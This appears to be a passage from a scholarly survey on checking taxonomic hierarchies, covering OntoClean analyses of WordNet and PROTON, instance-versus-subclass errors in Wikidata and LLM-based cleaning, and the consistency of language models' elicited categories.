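The 2001 repair replaced the nine top concepts with six: Aggregate, Object, Feature, Quality, Abstraction and Event. Entity had collected concepts that were hard to place, and most of them went to Aggregate and Object. The repair removed Possession from the top level because it is a role. It also moved holes and edges from Physical Object to Feature, because a hole can't exist without something to be a hole in. That makes holes dependent (+D), so they can't be objects if objects are independent (~D).

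Guarino's group later aligned the same synsets with DOLCE, an upper ontology (a set of very general categories that more specialised ontologies can share). Its categories are meant to follow language and common sense. The main division is between endurants, which are wholly present whenever they exist, and perdurants, which unfold over time. A sheet of paper is an endurant, and your reading of it is a perdurant.

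Aligning WordNet with DOLCE changed the hierarchy again. The 2001 version had kept most of Group together as a kind of ordinary object, but the alignment split it four ways. For instance, social groups became social objects that can act, and collections became physical objects that can't. Cognition moved from the abstractions to the mental objects. Accomplishments, states and processes replaced Event, which had absorbed Act, State and Phenomenon. These changes came more from DOLCE's finer categories than from conflicts between tags.

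When the group checked the constraints on rigidity, identity and unity, they found violations only of rigidity. They suspected this was because they had looked only at the upper levels, where criteria of identity and unity are very general, and because WordNet divides words into many senses, which leaves fewer classes that mix two meanings, like Country in Guarino and Welty's example.

The first reason is that a class as general as Entity can't be the parent in any violation of the rules. Guarino and Welty tag Entity +R, −I, −U and −D, and none of the forbidden combinations lists any of those tags for the parent. Finding no identity or unity clashes near the top is therefore weak evidence about the tens of thousands of synsets below.

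### Instance and subclass in Wikidata

Wikidata, a free database of general knowledge that anyone can edit, had about 110 million items in mid-2024. Unlike WordNet 1.6, it has separate relations for "instance of" and "subclass of", but its editors still confuse them.

Researchers detect confusion between instances and subclasses by working out the order of each class. An individual has order zero, a class of individuals has order one, a class of such classes has order two, and so on. An "instance of" link therefore goes up one order. For example, Cecil, a lion killed in Zimbabwe in 2015, is an instance of Lion, which is an instance of Species. A subclass link stays at the same order, because the child's instances are also the parent's instances. If Wikidata states that Earthquake is both an instance and a subclass of Natural Disaster, it contradicts itself, because Natural Disaster would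 have to be both one order above Earthquake and at the same order.

A short query finds every such pair. P31 is Wikidata's code for "instance of", P279 is its code for "subclass of", and the plus sign allows a chain of one or more links:

```
?item wdt:P31 ?class .
?item wdt:P279+ ?class .
```

*Applying a Multi-Level Modeling Theory to Assess Taxonomic Hierarchies in Wikidata* (Brasileiro, Almeida and colleagues) reports the first count, made on a copy of Wikidata from January 2016. *Evidence of Large-Scale Conceptual Disarray in Multi-Level Taxonomies in Wikidata* (Dadalto, Almeida and colleagues) repeats two of the three queries on a copy from September 2020.

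| Pattern | Example | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An item is an instance and a subclass of the same class. | Earthquake, under Natural Disaster | 14,320 | 2,035,434 |
| An item is a subclass of two classes, one of which is an instance of the other. | Crawler Excavator, under Excavator and Heavy Equipment | 257 (direct links) | 646 (direct links); 3,006,945 (chains of up to eight) |
| An item is an instance of a class and of that class's own class. | Central Park, under Urban Park and Park | 6,708 | not counted |

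In 2016, 17,819 classes were also instances of something, and 85% of them were involved in the first pattern. By 2020, the number of cases of this pattern had grown 142-fold, to about two million. Gene and Protein account for 85% of the 2020 total, because contributors and automated scripts imported entries in bulk from biological databases without settling whether each entry was a class or an individual.

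A typical example is the human gene TP53, which Wikidata listed as both an instance of Gene and a subclass of Protein-coding Gene, itself a subclass of Gene. Dadalto and colleagues think TP53 should be an instance of Protein-coding Gene, not a subclass. They suggest that nobody had noticed the error because Wikidata doesn't record the individual copies of TP53 in people's cells, so no absurd conclusion about a particular copy ever appeared.

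In Wikidata, Frank Hilker is an instance of Mayor, Mayor is a subclass of Public Office, and Public Office is a subclass of Position, so Frank Hilker is a position. Tim Berners-Lee was a profession in the 2016 data for the same reason. More than a third of the 2020 cases appear only when the query follows a chain of subclass links, and an editor who looks at one link at a time is likely to miss them.

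The query finds two statements that can't both be right, but it doesn't show which one to delete. For example, Rosso di Montalcino is both an instance of Wine and a subclass of Italian Wine. The "instance of" link is wrong if the instances of Wine are portions in glasses and barrels, while the subclass link is wrong if they are kinds of wine. English allows both readings, since "seven wines" usually means seven kinds.

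### Are they real defects?

Edits to Wikidata suggest that many of its statements confuse "instance of" with "subclass of". *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) examined deleted statements and found nearly half a million cases in which someone had changed one relation into the other. Laboratory Centrifuge, for example, had been an instance of Laboratory Equipment and became a subclass of it. People and import scripts were making these mistakes before anyone was generating hierarchies with large language models. The same confusion in a generated hierarchy is therefore evidence of a weakness peculiar to language models only if a comparable human-made hierarchy has less of it.

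Stricter rules flag more items that may not be errors. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, sampled items from six domains in a 2024 copy of Wikidata and found structural errors in at least 40% of them, and in nearly all of those from some technical domains. Their rules allow a class to be an instance only of the abstract item "class". Terrestrial Planet breaks that rule because it is an instance of Astronomical Object Type, yet Dadalto and colleagues present the same arrangement as correct. Zhao and Takeda argue against treating every flagged item as an error.

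Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024), in *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*, went on to make repairs. They searched all of Wikidata for classes that can't have a single order because some item is a subclass of both the class and one of its instances. The queries returned 84 million pairs, but these involved only 6,379 classes, and a single item caused the problem in 3,037 of them. A few of these classes, such as Entity, legitimately have instances of several orders.

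They also found 120 items that were instances of themselves, including several people, and judged 113 of them wrong. In 591 further cases, something was an instance of a person, and 538 of these came from one bad link that made "Ogham Person Concept" an instance of Human.

Removing these links by hand helped reduce the number of classes at the top of implausibly long chains of instances, six orders or more, from 1,413 to 722. In chemistry, Patel-Schneider and Doğan removed a source of conflict that affected more than 3,000 classes, but the number of classes with both order two and order three rose from 3,159 to 3,446 because other paths led to the same conflict. Other people were editing Wikidata in the meantime, so the changes in these counts do not measure the effect of the repairs precisely.

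Checking class order requires no tags, so a query can cover millions of links, whereas Gangemi and colleagues had to judge WordNet's classes by hand. But the check misses many false links. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) reports that someone made Linguistic Rights Activist a subclass of Social Movement, probably after misreading a label. Activists and movements are both individuals, so the two classes have the same order and the check finds no error. The mistake was found because Wikidata's statements about disjoint classes implied that nothing can be both a person and a movement.

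### Cleaning Wikidata with language models

Language models can judge links like that one without tags or orders. Peng, Bonald and Alam (2024), in *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models*, gave the open model Mixtral the labels and descriptions of the two classes in each link. The model had to answer "subclass", "superclass", "equivalent", "irrelevant" or "none", and a program then used the answers to cut links or merge classes. The program cut the path that had made City an indirect subclass of Mathematical Object, by way of Spatial Entity and Geometric Object.

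The resulting taxonomy, WiKC, has about 17,000 classes, compared with 4.1 million in Wikidata. Fixed rules, such as dropping classes without instances, account for most of that reduction. They brought the total down to about 40,000 before the model processed any links. To test the result, Peng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether statements such as "Paris is a city or town" were true, and WiKC scored higher than Wikidata at every depth. But this model was again Mixtral, so the test partly measures Mixtral's consistency with itself.

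In *WiCleanData*, Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026) asked three small open models two questions about every link from a class *a* to its parent *b* and took a majority vote.

| Is *a* a subclass of *b*? | Is *b* a subclass of *a*? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It keeps the link. |
| Yes | Yes | It merges the classes. |
| No | Yes | It cuts the link, or merges the classes if a cut would strand one. |
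| No | No | It cuts the link, unless that would strand more than three classes. |

This reduced the number of classes from 4.2 million to 35,000 and the average number of paths from a class to the top from 75 to 5. It also removed the path that classified every film as a condition through a link from Video Work to Video Recording, which is a technique.

The models check only one link at a time, and some errors are visible only in a chain of links. The models accept that a book is a communications medium, but further links lead from communications medium up to State. A book is not a state, so at least one link in the chain must be false, even if each looks acceptable alone.

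### Did repair improve anything else?

When the alignment of WordNet with DOLCE came out, early experiments in information retrieval looked encouraging, but its creators said that its effect on applications still needed proper testing.

The most direct evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who compared WiCleanData with Wikidata as background knowledge for a range of standard tasks. In the table, "known" scores cover only the test entities that the database contains, and "all" scores cover every test entity. Higher scores are better.

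| Task and measure | Wikidata, known | WiCleanData, known | Wikidata, all | WiCleanData, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 0.558 | 0.551 | 0.344 | 0.408 |
| Clustering, accuracy | 0.621 | 0.724 | 0.318 | 0.426 |
| Clustering, adjusted Rand index | 0.197 | 0.114 | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| Document similarity, combined correlation | 0.197 | 0.230 | 0.116 | 0.228 |
| Recommendation, F1 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

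Several scores improved, but the adjusted Rand index fell by 42% on known entities. This index measures how well the clusters match the true groups after allowing for chance. Classification improved only when the score covered all entities, which suggests that it improved because more of the test entities had a match in the cleaned database, not because better classes made them easier to classify.

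The cleaning also changed much more than the hierarchy. Peng and colleagues removed scholarly articles, external identifiers and entities without English labels, rewrote the rules on which types of thing each property accepts, and then dropped 7% of the remaining facts for breaking those rules. Any of these steps could have raised or lowered the scores. Isolating the effect of repairing the taxonomy would require keeping the facts fixed and changing only the subclass links, which none of these projects did.

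## The PROTON ontology: experts disagree about the tags

The OntoClean checks compare tags, so their results depend on who does the tagging. In *AEON*, Völker, Vrandečić and colleagues (2008) measured how far experts agree. They were building a program to tag classes automatically and needed tags from people to train and evaluate it. They found only 30 to 40 tagged classes in the literature, so they looked for experts to tag PROTON, a general-purpose ontology with 266 classes such as Accident, Alias and Woman.

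Most of the experts asked to do the tagging expected it to take more than a week, and some said a month. Two eventually agreed, including Aldo Gangemi, who had worked on the OntoClean analysis of WordNet. The third tagger was one of the study's authors. Each worked from a list of the classes, most with a short description, and spent four to six hours on it, about a minute per class. Together they assigned about 2,600 tags.

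### How often the experts agreed

The study calls the experts A1, A2 and A3. The table uses the study's relaxed count, which treats "not rigid" (−R) and "anti-rigid" (~R) as the same answer and combines the corresponding unity tags in the same way. A3 did not tag unity.

| Experts | Rigidity | Unity | Identity | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 58.7% | 61.1% | 66.4% | 48.6% |
| A1 and A3 | 63.0% | – | 71.7% | 75.0% |
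| A2 and A3 | 71.1% | – | 71.1% | 15.0% |
| All three | 46.3% | – | 54.5% | 15.0% |

Each percentage covers only the classes that all the experts in that row tagged. For rigidity, all three experts tagged 246 classes and agreed on 114 of them.

Even these figures are flattering, because two people who both answer "rigid" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer, then

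κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The study doesn't report it, but its counts for A1 and A2 are enough to work it out for rigidity:

| | A2: rigid | A2: not rigid |
|---|---|---|
| A1: rigid | 122 | 16 |
| A1: not rigid | 86 | 23 |

A1 and A2 agreed on 145 of 247 classes, so the observed agreement, p, is 0.587. A1 answered "rigid" for 55.9% of these classes and A2 for 84.2%. By chance, both would say "rigid" 47.0% of the time and both "not rigid" 7.0% of the time, so the expected agreement, e, is 0.540. Kappa is therefore about 0.10. A2 and A3 have the highest raw agreement on rigidity, but their kappa is only about 0.11 because both chose "rigid" for most classes. Kappa for A1 and A3 is a little higher, at about 0.22.

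The 15% agreement on dependence is much less informative. A3 tagged only 64 classes for dependence and marked 63 of them dependent, whereas A2 marked only 31 of 247 dependent. They agreed on nine of the 60 classes that both tagged. A3 may have left a class blank to mean "not dependent". If so, they agree on about 70% of classes, but kappa is still only about 0.04.

### Haste or different meanings

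The experts often agreed on classes that resemble the ones in Guarino and Welty's published example, but their agreement on the rest was close to chance. Völker and colleagues suspect that, with so little time, the experts reasoned by analogy with familiar examples instead of applying the definitions, a problem that more time might fix.

It might not resolve the disagreement about Island. Two experts tagged it as rigid, and the third tagged it as non-rigid, explaining that tides can turn some islands into peninsulas. Whether this argument works depends on what counts as an island. If an island is any piece of land surrounded by water, the land still exists at low tide but is no longer an island. If an island is a lasting landform with a name and a place on the map, it may still be an island at low tide. The two experts who chose "rigid" gave no reasons, so they may have had the landform in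 mind or may not have thought of tides.

Even careful analysts would still disagree about Dalai Lama, another example from the study. Someone who thinks that people choose a child to *become* the Dalai Lama will say the class is not rigid, since the child could have grown up without the title. Völker and colleagues describe a Buddhist belief that nobody becomes the Dalai Lama, because one *is* the Dalai Lama across many lives, which would make the class rigid. An analyst who tags the class therefore has to take a side on a religious question that the ontology's developers may have left open.

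Experts also disagree when they sort things into the categories of an upper ontology. In *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes* (2018), Stevens, Lord and colleagues asked eight experts in the Basic Formal Ontology, which is widely used in biomedicine, to classify 46 everyday things related to travel. On average, only 51% of the experts chose the category that the researchers had chosen. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.52. That is well above the PROTON figures, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because these experts chose from a list of categories instead of tagging meta-properties.

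All eight experts called a tourist a role and a person an object, both of which are close to textbook examples. Stevens and colleagues had called clubbing a collection of processes, because each dancer is dancing separately. None of the experts agreed, and seven called it a single process. Stevens and colleagues suspect that these seven were thinking of one crowd in one place, dancing to one piece of music. Either answer is reasonable when the question is only "what is clubbing?"

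### Tagging by web search

AEON, the program that Völker and colleagues built, gathers evidence from the web by putting each class name into a set of stock phrases and searching for them on Google. For example, if people often write that someone "is no longer a student", then Student is probably not rigid.

| Meta-property | Phrases, with example classes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rigidity | "is no longer a student", "became a student", "while being a student" | Against |
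| Unity | "part of a car", "two cars" | For |
| Unity | "amount of water" | Against |
| Identity | "is identified by", "consists of two parts" | For |
| Dependence | "cannot be a parent without" | For |

Common words produce more hits for any phrase, so AEON divides the hits for a phrase by the hits for the class name alone. For example, if "is no longer a student" had 500 hits and "student" had a million, the score would be 0.0005. A grammatical filter first discards misleading matches, such as "is no longer a computer hacker" when the class is Computer. The scores for all the phrases then go to a decision tree, a classifier that learns from an expert's tags which scores go with which tag. Völker and colleagues trained separate classifiers on each expert's tags and tested them on classes not used in training.

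The method can't distinguish a drinking glass, which has unity, from the glass in a window, which doesn't. It found no rigidity phrases for about 20% of classes, and the study left these classes out of the scores. Its evidence is also incomplete, because web pages mostly record changes that people chose to write about, while rigidity concerns what *could* happen.

The study scores AEON with the F-measure, which combines two things: how many of the program's "rigid" answers are right, and how many of the expert's rigid classes it finds. The program gets another F-measure for its "not rigid" answers, and the final score is the average of the two. These are the averages across the experts, out of 100:

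| Meta-property | AEON | Random tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Rigidity | 60.6 | 46.6 |
| Identity | 59.5 | 45.6 |
| Unity | 56.7 | 49.7 |
| Dependence | 54.3 | 42.1 |

AEON beats random tagging on all four sets of tags, although the study reports the best of several classifiers for each set, which raises its scores. Random tagging here means tossing a coin, which is easy to beat when most classes are rigid. Always answering "rigid" would match A1 on about 57% of the test classes, A2 on 84% and A3 on 76%. AEON's published results imply that it matched them on about 63%, 82% and 71%, so it did better than always answering "rigid" only for A1.

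The trivial rule would never find a rigidity clash, because a clash requires a class that isn't rigid. AEON found an average of 38% of the classes that an expert had tagged as not rigid, and 45% of its "not rigid" answers were correct. Völker and colleagues point out that AEON sometimes agreed with an expert much more than the experts agreed with each other. The comparison isn't quite fair, because AEON had learned from the tags of the expert it was compared with, and the other experts had not. Later work, such as *Using Large Language Models for OntoClean-based Ontology Refinement* (2024), uses language models to do the tagging.

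### What the check found in PROTON

With the tags in place, Völker and colleagues translated PROTON's subclass links, the tags and the OntoClean constraints into OWL. Software then looked for a small set of statements that contradict one another, removed one of them, and repeated this until no contradictions remained. It counted these clashes:

| Source of the tags | Rigidity | Unity | Identity | Dependence | Total |
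|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| A2 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| A3 | 3 | – | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Only tags all three chose | 0 | – | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AEON trained on A1 | 23 | 43 | 7 | 1 | 74 |
| AEON trained on A2 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| AEON trained on A3 | 1 | – | 30 | 0 | 31 |

The hierarchy is the same in every row. A1's tags mostly produce objections about rigidity and A3's mostly about identity, so the two experts would have sent PROTON's authors quite different lists of things to fix. The totals are also approximate. As Vrandečić (2010) explains in *Ontology Evaluation*, removing one statement can resolve several contradictions at once, so another run of the software may give a different count.

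AEON's totals are upper bounds. The program doesn't distinguish "not rigid" from "anti-rigid", or "no unity" from "anti-unity", so Völker and colleagues used the stricter tag wherever they could. This choice probably explains many of the 43 unity clashes, because the experts rarely used anti-unity.

The software's rigidity rule is also stricter than OntoClean's. Its formula implies that every parent of a rigid class must be rigid, while OntoClean bars only *anti-rigid* parents. The software would therefore reject placing Human under Thing With a Brain in *The Wizard of Oz*, which OntoClean allows. A2 and A3 never used the anti-rigid tag, so the ten rigidity clashes in their rows seem to come from this stricter rule.

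Völker and colleagues discuss three clashes from the automatic tagging in detail, but they don't estimate how many of the others are real defects. The clearest concerns Group, the parent of Organization and an ancestor of Political Party. PROTON describes a group as agents who are "not organized in any way", so an organisation can't be one. The tags also conflict, since Group is tagged with anti-unity and Organization with unity. This is almost the same mistake as treating a bridge club as a group of people, and a careful reader of PROTON's description of Group could have found it without any tags.

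It is harder to judge whether Hotel belongs under Building. A building has a height and a hotel has a manager, and people count the rooms differently for each. Someone who uses "hotel" to mean the business should remove the link, but could keep it if they mean the premises.

In the third case, Company was tagged anti-rigid and its child Media Company was tagged rigid. Völker and colleagues accept that Media Company belongs under Company and attribute the clash to the tags. If being a company is a role that an organisation plays while it aims to make a profit, a company can become a charity and survive, and so can a media company, so both classes should be anti-rigid. If Company is a lasting kind of thing, both should be rigid. They suggest that the taggers used two different notions of a company. But since these tags came from AEON, the clash may only reflect how often each phrase appears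 on the web.

### Does disagreement undermine the method?

If competent people tag the same class differently, a clash between tags may reflect the tagger's judgment more than a fault in the hierarchy. The PROTON results support this concern, at least for quick tagging by outsiders. A1 and A2 agreed on rigidity only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Between them, they would have given PROTON's developers 38 objections, with no way to tell which ones to act on.

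Guarino and Welty, in their account of OntoClean, treat such disagreement as useful because it reveals differences between modellers' choices. Looking back on the AEON work, Vrandečić takes a similar view. He treats deciding what a class really is as part of building an ontology, not evaluating one, and leaves the evaluator to decide whether each clash comes from a wrong tag or a wrong link.

That defence works best when people tag their own classes, as Hernández and colleagues did, or can ask the person who wrote them. The PROTON experts had to guess what someone else meant from a name and a sentence or so. Their disagreements were useful only when someone gave a reason. A modeller can learn from the remark about tides what to clarify in the definition of Island, but couldn't learn that from a bare −R. The study therefore shows that tags from hurried outsiders are unreliable, but it is a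 weak test of OntoClean as a way for modellers to argue with each other.

If the objection from disagreement is right, PROTON doesn't supply the answer key needed to measure how accurately a checker tags classes. If A1's tags were the key, A2 would get 41% of the rigidity tags wrong. Keeping only the classes on which all three experts agreed would leave 114, of which 106 are rigid, so a program that always answered "rigid" would score 93%.

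A majority vote would produce a key for every class, but it would mark Island as rigid and discard the argument about tides. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) criticises majority voting because it forces a consensus and hides real ambiguity in the material. The choice of key can also change the score substantially. The eight experts in the travel study scored 51% against the authors' answers and 69% against the experts' own majority vote. A better key would need clearer instructions, more time, and a discussion in which the experts explained their tags before anyone measured agreement again.

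If exposing disagreement is the purpose, some classes have no single correct tag, and an accuracy score for them is meaningless. Welty later took this position about labelling in general. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) reject the ideal of one correct answer and propose recording the range of reasonable interpretations across many people. Their examples are sentences, but the idea extends easily enough to classes. An audit could tag each class in every defensible way and check which links fail under each set of tags. Organization under Group fails on PROTON's own description, so the audit can count it as a defect. Hotel under Building fails only if a hotel is a business, so the audit should report that condition and leave the decision to the person who wrote the hierarchy or, if a language model wrote it, to the people who plan to use it.

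## ChatGPT's top-level categories: is there one hierarchy to audit?

The experts who tagged PROTON disagreed about the tags, but they all worked from the same 266 classes. A language model can produce different classes and links each time someone asks, so an auditor first has to decide which hierarchy to check. Köhler and Neuhaus faced this problem in 2024, when they tried to work out the most general categories in ChatGPT 3.5's answers. That model is long out of date, but anyone who elicits a hierarchy still faces the same problem.

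### Why they didn't ask for the categories

Köhler and Neuhaus asked ChatGPT directly which top-level categories it uses. It listed categories from the philosophical literature, which were not necessarily the ones in its other answers. Small changes to the question also produced different lists.

Asking for definitions was no better. ChatGPT defined physical entities as having a tangible, material existence and abstract entities as lacking one, so everything should be one or the other. But it sometimes answered that shadows lack a tangible, material existence and still aren't abstract.

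GPT-4.1, the model behind an earlier version of GPTKB, shows a similar mismatch between its science-heavy taxonomy and its facts. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* reports that 84% of 1,000 entities sampled from those facts fell under Humanities or Arts and 0.2% under Science. This mismatch is weaker evidence than the shadows, because a taxonomy can reasonably have branches with few members.

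Köhler and Neuhaus therefore asked ChatGPT to compare and classify things. They reused the categories from its answer about the monkey and the hammer in further questions, such as how a monkey differs from its behaviour or whether shadows are inanimate objects. They avoided philosophers' terms because a model asked to explain a term will usually write as if the thing it names exists.

They asked similar questions in different wordings and kept only the categories that ChatGPT used consistently across contexts. They published the conversations but don't report how often each category recurred, so it is hard to tell how strict the selection was.

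### The ontology of a text

Köhler and Neuhaus needed a definition that didn't assume the model has concepts, so they defined the ontology of a text. A text T is committed to a category K if T logically entails that Ks exist. For example, "my neighbour's dog is asleep" entails that there are dogs. An ontology of T is a set of sentences about how the categories T is committed to are related, and it must be consistent with T as far as possible.

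The definition works less well for a text that contradicts itself. In standard logic a contradiction entails everything, so a transcript that calls shadows both concrete and not concrete would also entail that unicorns exist. The definition therefore needs a weaker kind of entailment for such texts. The definition also doesn't guarantee a single result. An ontology of that transcript can leave shadows out, but if it includes them, it must contradict one of the two statements, and the definition doesn't determine which.

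### The hierarchy

Under the most general category, Entity, Köhler and Neuhaus found three branches. Concrete and abstract entities are disjoint, while features can be either.

| Branch | Categories below it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete entity | Objects, which are natural or artificial | A bird, a stone, a tool |
| Concrete entity | Occurrences, including actions and phenomena | A kickflip, birds flying south |
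| Abstract entity | Concepts | Time |
| Abstract entity | Values | A moral value, a number |
| Abstract entity | Processes | Photosynthesis |
| Abstract entity | Characteristics, including attributes and relationships | Apples being round |
| Feature | (none listed) | My apple being round |

Someone who knows the Basic Formal Ontology would recognise much of this hierarchy, such as objects that take part in occurrences and have qualities and roles. But that ontology has no category for abstract entities, whereas this hierarchy first divides entities into abstract and concrete. This division also separates things most people would put together. For example, it classes a skateboard ride as a process, and therefore abstract, but a kickflip during the ride as an action, and therefore concrete.

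Köhler and Neuhaus didn't apply OntoClean to the hierarchy, but one of its links looks wrong even without OntoClean's tags. They divide properties into quantities and qualities. They describe properties as objective and measurable, but qualities as subjective. If nothing can be both objective and subjective in the same sense, no quality is a property.

### Shadows, flags and coins

Köhler and Neuhaus asked ChatGPT the same question about shadows in two conversations. In one, it classified a shadow as a concrete entity because shadows are an observable part of the physical world. In the other, it said that shadows are observable but aren't concrete entities, because they aren't objects. ChatGPT may have used "entity" for anything at all in the first answer and only for objects in the second. Köhler and Neuhaus reject this explanation because it treats the text as if someone had meant something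 by it, and they attribute the difference to chance.

Both explanations can be partly right. Chance may decide which answer appears in a given conversation, but English speakers use "entity" in both ways, which is probably why both answers are likely. An auditor needs to know about the two uses, whatever caused a particular answer.

ChatGPT contradicted itself about national flags within a single conversation. It gave them as an example of something both physical and abstract, then answered that a national flag is physical and not abstract. The term "national flag" can refer to a piece of cloth or to a design. If someone burns the cloth, the design still exists, and thousands of other flags may share it.

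ChatGPT also treated a coin as both concrete and abstract, where an ontologist would separate the coin from the value it represents. Similarly, Köhler and Neuhaus note that ontologists distinguish a hammer as an object from a hammer as a function. OntoClean tags show why it matters which sense an analyst has in mind:

| Word | Sense | Rigidity | What makes it the same one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | A tool made for hammering | +R | It is the same tool. |
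| Hammer | Whatever someone is hammering with | ~R | It is the same object, for instance the same stone. |
| Coin | A stamped piece of metal | +R | It is the same piece of metal. |
| Coin | An amount of money | +R | It is the same amount. |

An analyst could correctly tag Hammer as rigid (+R) after reading one answer and as anti-rigid (~R) after reading another. Thing in Use is anti-rigid, so it can be the parent of an anti-rigid Hammer but not of a rigid one. The link "every hammer is a thing in use" therefore passes or fails depending on which answer the analyst read first.

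The two senses of "coin" have the same rigidity tag but different identity criteria. Two one-euro coins are two pieces of metal but only one amount, so a hierarchy that places coins under amounts of money repeats the mistake of placing time intervals under durations. Both mistakes can be fixed by splitting the class, as Guarino and Welty did with Country.

ChatGPT also classified litter as an artefact in some conversations but not in others. Here the word may have only one sense. Litter is whatever people have dropped, so it is anti-rigid, and OntoClean allows an anti-rigid class under a rigid one such as Artefact. Classifying litter as an artefact is still wrong, because litter can include things nobody manufactured, such as an apple core.

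Even the meaning of "exists" changed between ChatGPT's answers. It said that the late actor Kirk Douglas is the father of Michael Douglas, and that this entails that Kirk Douglas exists. It then said that he no longer exists in the physical sense. Welty and Andersen's versions of rigidity differ on the same point.

Some of the inconsistencies seem to pass down the hierarchy. Shadows are a kind of phenomenon, and ChatGPT also varied on whether phenomena are concrete or abstract. An auditor who finds several unstable classes should therefore look for an unstable parent.

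### The stable core

ChatGPT's classifications usually stayed the same when Köhler and Neuhaus rephrased the question. It reliably separated objects from occurrences and a person from that person's life. Its answer on whether a glacier is an object or an occurrence varied between conversations but not within one. Köhler and Neuhaus call the repeatable part a stable core, and say that in this sense ChatGPT does use a top-level ontology. Because they selected categories for their consistency, the hierarchy was bound to look fairly stable. Their claim that most answers stayed the same after rewording is more informative, but they give no percentage.

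Köhler and Neuhaus deny that this core reveals an underlying conception. They argue that the model only maps each sequence of words to probabilities for the next one, and that texts that so easily contradict each other do not express a coherent view. They therefore reject the idea that a model trained on millions of texts has absorbed a view of the world shared by the people who wrote them.

This shows that the *answers* don't form one coherent scheme, but the model may still have a more coherent one internally. People also contradict themselves when someone rewords a question, and we don't conclude that they have no concepts. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) found open models that failed questions about a taxonomy although their internal representations encoded it almost perfectly. For an audit of elicited links, however, the consistency of the answers matters more than the model's internal representations.

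### Rewording, reversing and chaining the questions

In *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (2024), Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues measured that consistency on a small Wikidata hierarchy of medical specialists. For each link, they asked four versions of one question, such as "Is a surgeon a medical specialist?" and "Is every surgeon a medical specialist?" They also asked about reversed links, pairs of unrelated specialists, and chains from orthopaedic paediatric surgeon up to medical specialist. A group of questions counts as inconsistent if a model answers some correctly and others incorrectly. They then repeated the test with correct statements about the hierarchy added to the prompt.

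| Type of group | Groups | Inconsistent, across nine models | With correct statements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single links | 96 | 4–41% | 6–14% |
| Chains of links | 12 | 17–33% | 0–25% |
| Inherited properties | 11 | 36–55% | 0–27% |
| All | 119 | 9–41% | 5–14% |

Even with the answers in the prompt, every model contradicted itself at least once. But some of the failures may be due to flawed questions. Seven of the nine models failed exactly four of the 11 groups on inherited properties, which could mean that the same few questions were unclear. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues also expected "no" to questions like "Is a surgeon a hypnotherapist?", although one person can be both. One model correctly answered that a surgeon might also work in infection control, but the test counted this answer as inconsistent. Asking whether *every* surgeon is *necessarily* a hypnotherapist would have avoided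 the problem.

Newer models still contradict themselves, though how often depends heavily on the measure. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions and four logical variants of each. One question is whether cats are mammals, and one of its variants is the same question with a double negation. Most of the set tests general logic rather than subclass links. A model counts as consistent on a question only if it gets all five versions right. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the score a model would get if every version were as easy as the original and the model's errors were independent.

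| Model, April 2026 | Original right | All five right | Expected from five chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 85.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93.2% |

Only the two GPT-5.4 models did worse than this simple calculation predicts. Their main difficulty was logical rewording, especially negation. Putting a question in the passive voice made little difference to any of the models.

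Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length raised its consistency on nested negations from 50% to 94%, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". It answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions, and Gu and Chen count each of these as wrong. The drop matters for eliciting hierarchies because every subclass link is an "all" statement.

Chains of links give a more puzzling result. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested models that had been trained only to predict text. They compared how probable each model made "dog" and "mammal" as endings for "A golden retriever is a". If p is the adjusted probability of "dog" and q that of "mammal", the rule "if it is a dog, it is a mammal" gets the score

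1 − p(1 − q)

Three of the four combinations of true and false satisfy the rule, so a model passes if it scores above 0.75. On a similar test with two links and the conclusion that follows from them, the smallest Gemma 3 model passed 81% of the time and the largest 40%. Larger Llama and Qwen models also tended to do worse than smaller ones.

The formula suggests a fairly harmless explanation. A model with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 rates both statements as more likely than not, but it scores 0.64 and fails. A model with p = q = 0.1 gives both statements about the golden retriever a low probability, yet it scores 0.91 and passes. Richardson and colleagues found that larger models increasingly preferred the specific word to the general one. Most people would also finish the sentence with "dog", without denying that the animal is a mammal. The result is better evidence that subclass links shouldn't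 be read off word probabilities than that large models reject those links.

### The effect of the prompt

The role a prompt gives the model can also change the links. In *Automatic Ontology Term Typing by LLMs*, Bhattacharya, de Boer and Sosnovsky gave GPT-4o a flat list of classes and asked it to pick the class of an individual, such as a particular wine, and the classes above it. They measured precision as the share of correct classes among the model's top N answers, where N is the number of correct classes.

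| Role in the prompt | Wines ontology | Digital evidence ontology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Expert in ontologies | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Expert in the topic | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Expert in both | 0.77 | 0.30 |

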